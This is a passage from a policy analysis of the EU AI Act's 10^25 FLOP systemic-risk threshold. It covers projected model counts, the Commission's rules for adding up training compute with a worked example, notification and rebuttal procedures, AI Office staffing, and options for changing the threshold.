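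Figures for 2025 also suggest that Kumar and Manning's 40% training share is too high. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. If final training runs again used less than half of the research and development compute, they took less than 25% of the total. A 25% share across the whole industry would mean about three fewer new models a year at each threshold.

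*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a 2026 collection of Epoch AI's posts, includes a forecast that no data centre will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. This would limit the largest training run but hardly affect the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, because Colossus 2 could perform about 50 times that much computation in 100 days.

Training runs may also stop getting longer. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027 unless developers use more chips. In Kumar and Manning's method, halving the compute of every model in 2028 would remove four or five new models above each threshold, or about 9% of that year's new models above 10^25 FLOP and 13% of those above 10^26.

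## How many of the counted models do the EU rules cover, and can a fixed threshold last?

There appears to be no public count of the models that the EU rules cover, and a database count is a poor substitute. Epoch AI counts models released anywhere in the world, while the AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market and has its own rules for adding up their compute. Some of these differences raise the legal count relative to the database count, and others lower it.

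### What counts as cumulative compute?

For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, providers must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, under the guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. For the 10^23 threshold, they add up only the compute that directly changed the model's parameters. The broader sum works like this:

| Activity | Counted towards 10^25? |
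|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during post-training | No |
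| Evaluations and safety tests | No |

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the threshold, because the developer needed all 100 to find those ten. Compute for a failed experiment doesn't count, because the experiment informed the researchers without contributing to the model's training. Compute used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

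When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the smaller model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the larger model but includes any compute the larger model used in generating non-public training data for it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company pre-trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. A parent model with 400 billion parameters then generates 1.5 trillion tokens of problems and solutions, and the company trains the new model on the best tenth of those tokens. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the new model generates 500 billion tokens of attempted solutions and trains on them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6.

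| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best tenth | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^11) | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Writing attempted solutions | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) | 2 × 10^23 |
| Training on the attempts | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) | 6 × 10^23 |
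| Total | | 1.06 × 10^25 |

A researcher who knew only the number of parameters and pre-training tokens would estimate 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and leave the model out of the count. The company would still have to notify the Commission, because the total includes the compute used to generate synthetic samples that were later discarded. If only the best tenth of the synthetic data counted, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold.

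The Commission does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule should include the attempts, because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

If the company trained the parent on 15 trillion tokens, the training took another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the total in the table, and none of that compute counts towards the smaller model.

The same could happen to real models whose estimated compute is just below the threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, estimated at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would pass 10^25 if the activities missing from that estimate added 27%.

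### Which other rules change the count?

The Act applies only to models that reach the EU market, whether paid or free. A provider can put a model on the market through a download, a chatbot, a mobile app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). A Chinese model available only in China is in Epoch AI's database, but the Act does not cover it.

The EU rules can cover a model that the public never sees, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The European Commission gives the example of a model that a company uses only internally, for work that is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU. Databases are likely to miss such models.

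The EU rules for general-purpose models do not cover narrow-purpose models, however much compute they used. This exclusion mostly affects the count above 10^23 FLOP, where Epoch AI's total includes game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero. Above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI lists only language models and video generators, and the Commission normally treats both as general-purpose.

Later versions from the same provider do not add to the count either. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run, and it treats everything the provider later builds on that run as the same model. This is close to Epoch AI's rule of counting distinct training runs.

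The Commission's guidelines do not settle how to add up the compute when one base model has several versions. Suppose a provider pre-trains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and develops two versions of it, each with another 2 × 10^24. Each version has a total of 9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, but the provider has used 1.1 × 10^25 on what the Commission considers one model.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

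For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification would have to use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to meet this test. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently do. If one does and the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the second company does not normally become a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's total is below the threshold. Apparently neither would have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could designate the model anyway.

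The transition dates have the largest effect on the existing list of 33 models. Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. The newest models on Epoch AI's list date from May 2025, so nearly all the listed models sold in the EU are still in this transition period. The list therefore gives almost no indication of which models must comply in late 2026.

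If new models arrive evenly through each year, Kumar and Manning's median projections imply about 41 new models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and the end of 2026. The reconstructed Epoch AI figures imply about 56. These are rough worldwide totals, so they include models that never reach the EU.

The list of 33 is more useful for August 2027, when the older models must also comply. Removing the two Inflection models at exactly 10^25 FLOP, the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth and three possible duplicates (o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) leaves 27. The number could fall further if some are not on the EU market, or rise if any of the 22 undecided models are above the threshold.

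### When must a provider notify the Commission?

Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks from making it to notify the Commission.

The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before a database can list it. Developers may also cancel some models after notifying the Commission, so notifications could outnumber released models.

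A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not have systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should support its argument with actual or predicted benchmark results. Safety measures are not a valid argument because, in the Commission's view, they reduce a risk that the model still has.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's rebuttal. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. A model with an accepted rebuttal would still be counted among models above 10^25 FLOP, but not among models with systemic risk.

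The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to an earlier Commission question-and-answer page. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

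### What has the Commission published about notified models?

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public, and there appear to be no official figures for notifications, successful rebuttals, designations or providers of models with systemic risk.

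According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which enforces these rules, has received information from providers and talked with them about compliance since August 2025. The Commission gives no numbers, and neither does its notice on the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The closest public figure is the number of companies the Commission has questioned. On 1 September 2026 it said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the AI sector, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). These include providers of ordinary general-purpose models, so the number of companies with a systemic-risk model may be much smaller. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers.

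The AI Office must have its own working list of models with systemic risk, because it sent their providers extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes these questions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and dates the first requests to 24 August.

### Has the 10^25 threshold changed?

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission does not appear to have formally proposed a different figure by early December 2026. The AI Act empowers the Commission to change the figure through a delegated act, without a new law, and the Commission has said that such an act could also add further thresholds.

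The Act's recitals call for adjusting the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with benchmarks, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* shows. The European Commission says it "must" update the threshold when necessary.

In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

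The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, the changes include later dates for high-risk AI systems, two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers for the AI Office. The changes it highlights do not include a new compute threshold.

### What could the EU do about rising counts?

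There are five main options. Kumar and Manning's medians show what three of them would do to the number of models:

| Option | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 |
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 |
| Count models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year | 14 to 16 new models a year |

**One option is to keep the threshold and hire more staff.** A fixed figure lets companies know years ahead which rules will apply. The work should also grow more slowly than the number of models, because a provider can reuse some policies and governance measures for all of its models.

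However, the AI Office has only 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). These two teams have about one person for each of the 77 models projected for the end of 2026. Keeping that ratio in 2028 would take about 154 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the whole office, but even if all of them joined these two teams, they would have 110 people.

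Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that has called for active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This would make the workload manageable without changing the law, but every other provider above the threshold would still have to meet all the same obligations, even if the office rarely checked on it.

**Raising the threshold** to 10^26 FLOP would be simple and would match the figure used in California, New York and Illinois. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would remove more than two thirds of the models at the end of 2026.

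The relief would not last long. The same forecast projects 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, more than it projects above 10^25 at the end of 2026. On Epoch AI's median path, this takes a little over a year.

A higher threshold could also miss important models. GPT-5, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been below it, so the Commission might have had to designate the model individually.

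A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, would rise automatically and keep the number of new models above it fairly stable, as long as compute does not spread across many more developers.

But one company's training run would then change another company's duties. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25, close to the estimate for GPT-5. If Anthropic's Mythos used 10^27, as one informal estimate suggests, the threshold would double and GPT-5 would fall well below it. A company planning a training run could not be sure which rules would apply when the run finished.

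Publishing the threshold would also reveal the size of the largest run, which its developer may consider a trade secret. The Commission could reduce both problems by updating a rounded figure once a year.

Capability tests come closer than training compute does to measuring what the law is meant to address. They could identify a dangerous model trained with little compute and clear a weak one trained with a lot, and disputes over synthetic data or distillation would not affect them.

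The main disadvantage of the tests is that, before training begins, a provider can estimate compute but can only predict test results. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Regulators would still need a way to choose which models to test, and compute is an easy first filter. The tests would therefore work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

One option is to **regulate developers instead of models**. There are far fewer developers than models, and three companies accounted for 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. A company's security and risk management also usually cover all of its models. Rules for developers would avoid the question of when a new version becomes a new model.

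Rules that apply to companies instead of models would also need a threshold, such as total compute or research spending, and some companies would be just below it. A small developer with one very capable model might not be covered, while a large one would have duties for models that pose little risk. The Act's duties apply to models, so this option would probably require new legislation, while adjusting the compute threshold would not.

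### Does risk depend on compute or on distance from the frontier?

The choice between these options depends partly on whether a model becomes less dangerous when better models appear. The 10^25 FLOP threshold was a fifth of the compute used for the largest training run in 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, and is about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. If risk depends on what a model can do, older models are as risky as before. If it depends on how close a model is to the frontier, the threshold now covers many models that no longer need special attention.

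The case for a fixed threshold is that a model's abilities don't shrink when a competitor releases a better one. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025, it can still do so in 2028. The same compute also produces more capable models over time. If algorithms become 1.8 to 5.3 times more efficient each year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP three years from now would match one of about 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP today. On this view, the threshold should stay where it is or even fall.

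Supporters of a relative threshold can reply that new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, which regulators know least about. By the time many developers can train an equally capable model, researchers have had years to study earlier ones, and defenders can use better models themselves. On this view, the AI Office's limited staff would do more good by focusing on the most capable models.

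Which argument is stronger may depend on the type of risk. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with older models exploit them, so a model's distance from the frontier matters a lot. Better models may do less to protect people against a biological weapon, because vaccines and protective equipment take time to make and distribute. A fixed level of capability seems the more sensible test for that risk.

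The AI Act sets a fixed compute threshold but defines systemic risk by comparison with "the most advanced models", a standard the European Commission expects to rise over time. When a provider argues that its model does not pose systemic risk, the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and whether that amount still indicates one of the most advanced models.

As frontier models advance, a provider whose model is slightly above the threshold should therefore find it easier to argue successfully that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission accepts many such arguments, the threshold will in practice become relative to the frontier. That would limit the number of models classified as having systemic risk, but the AI Office would have to assess each case, and the number of notifications would keep rising.
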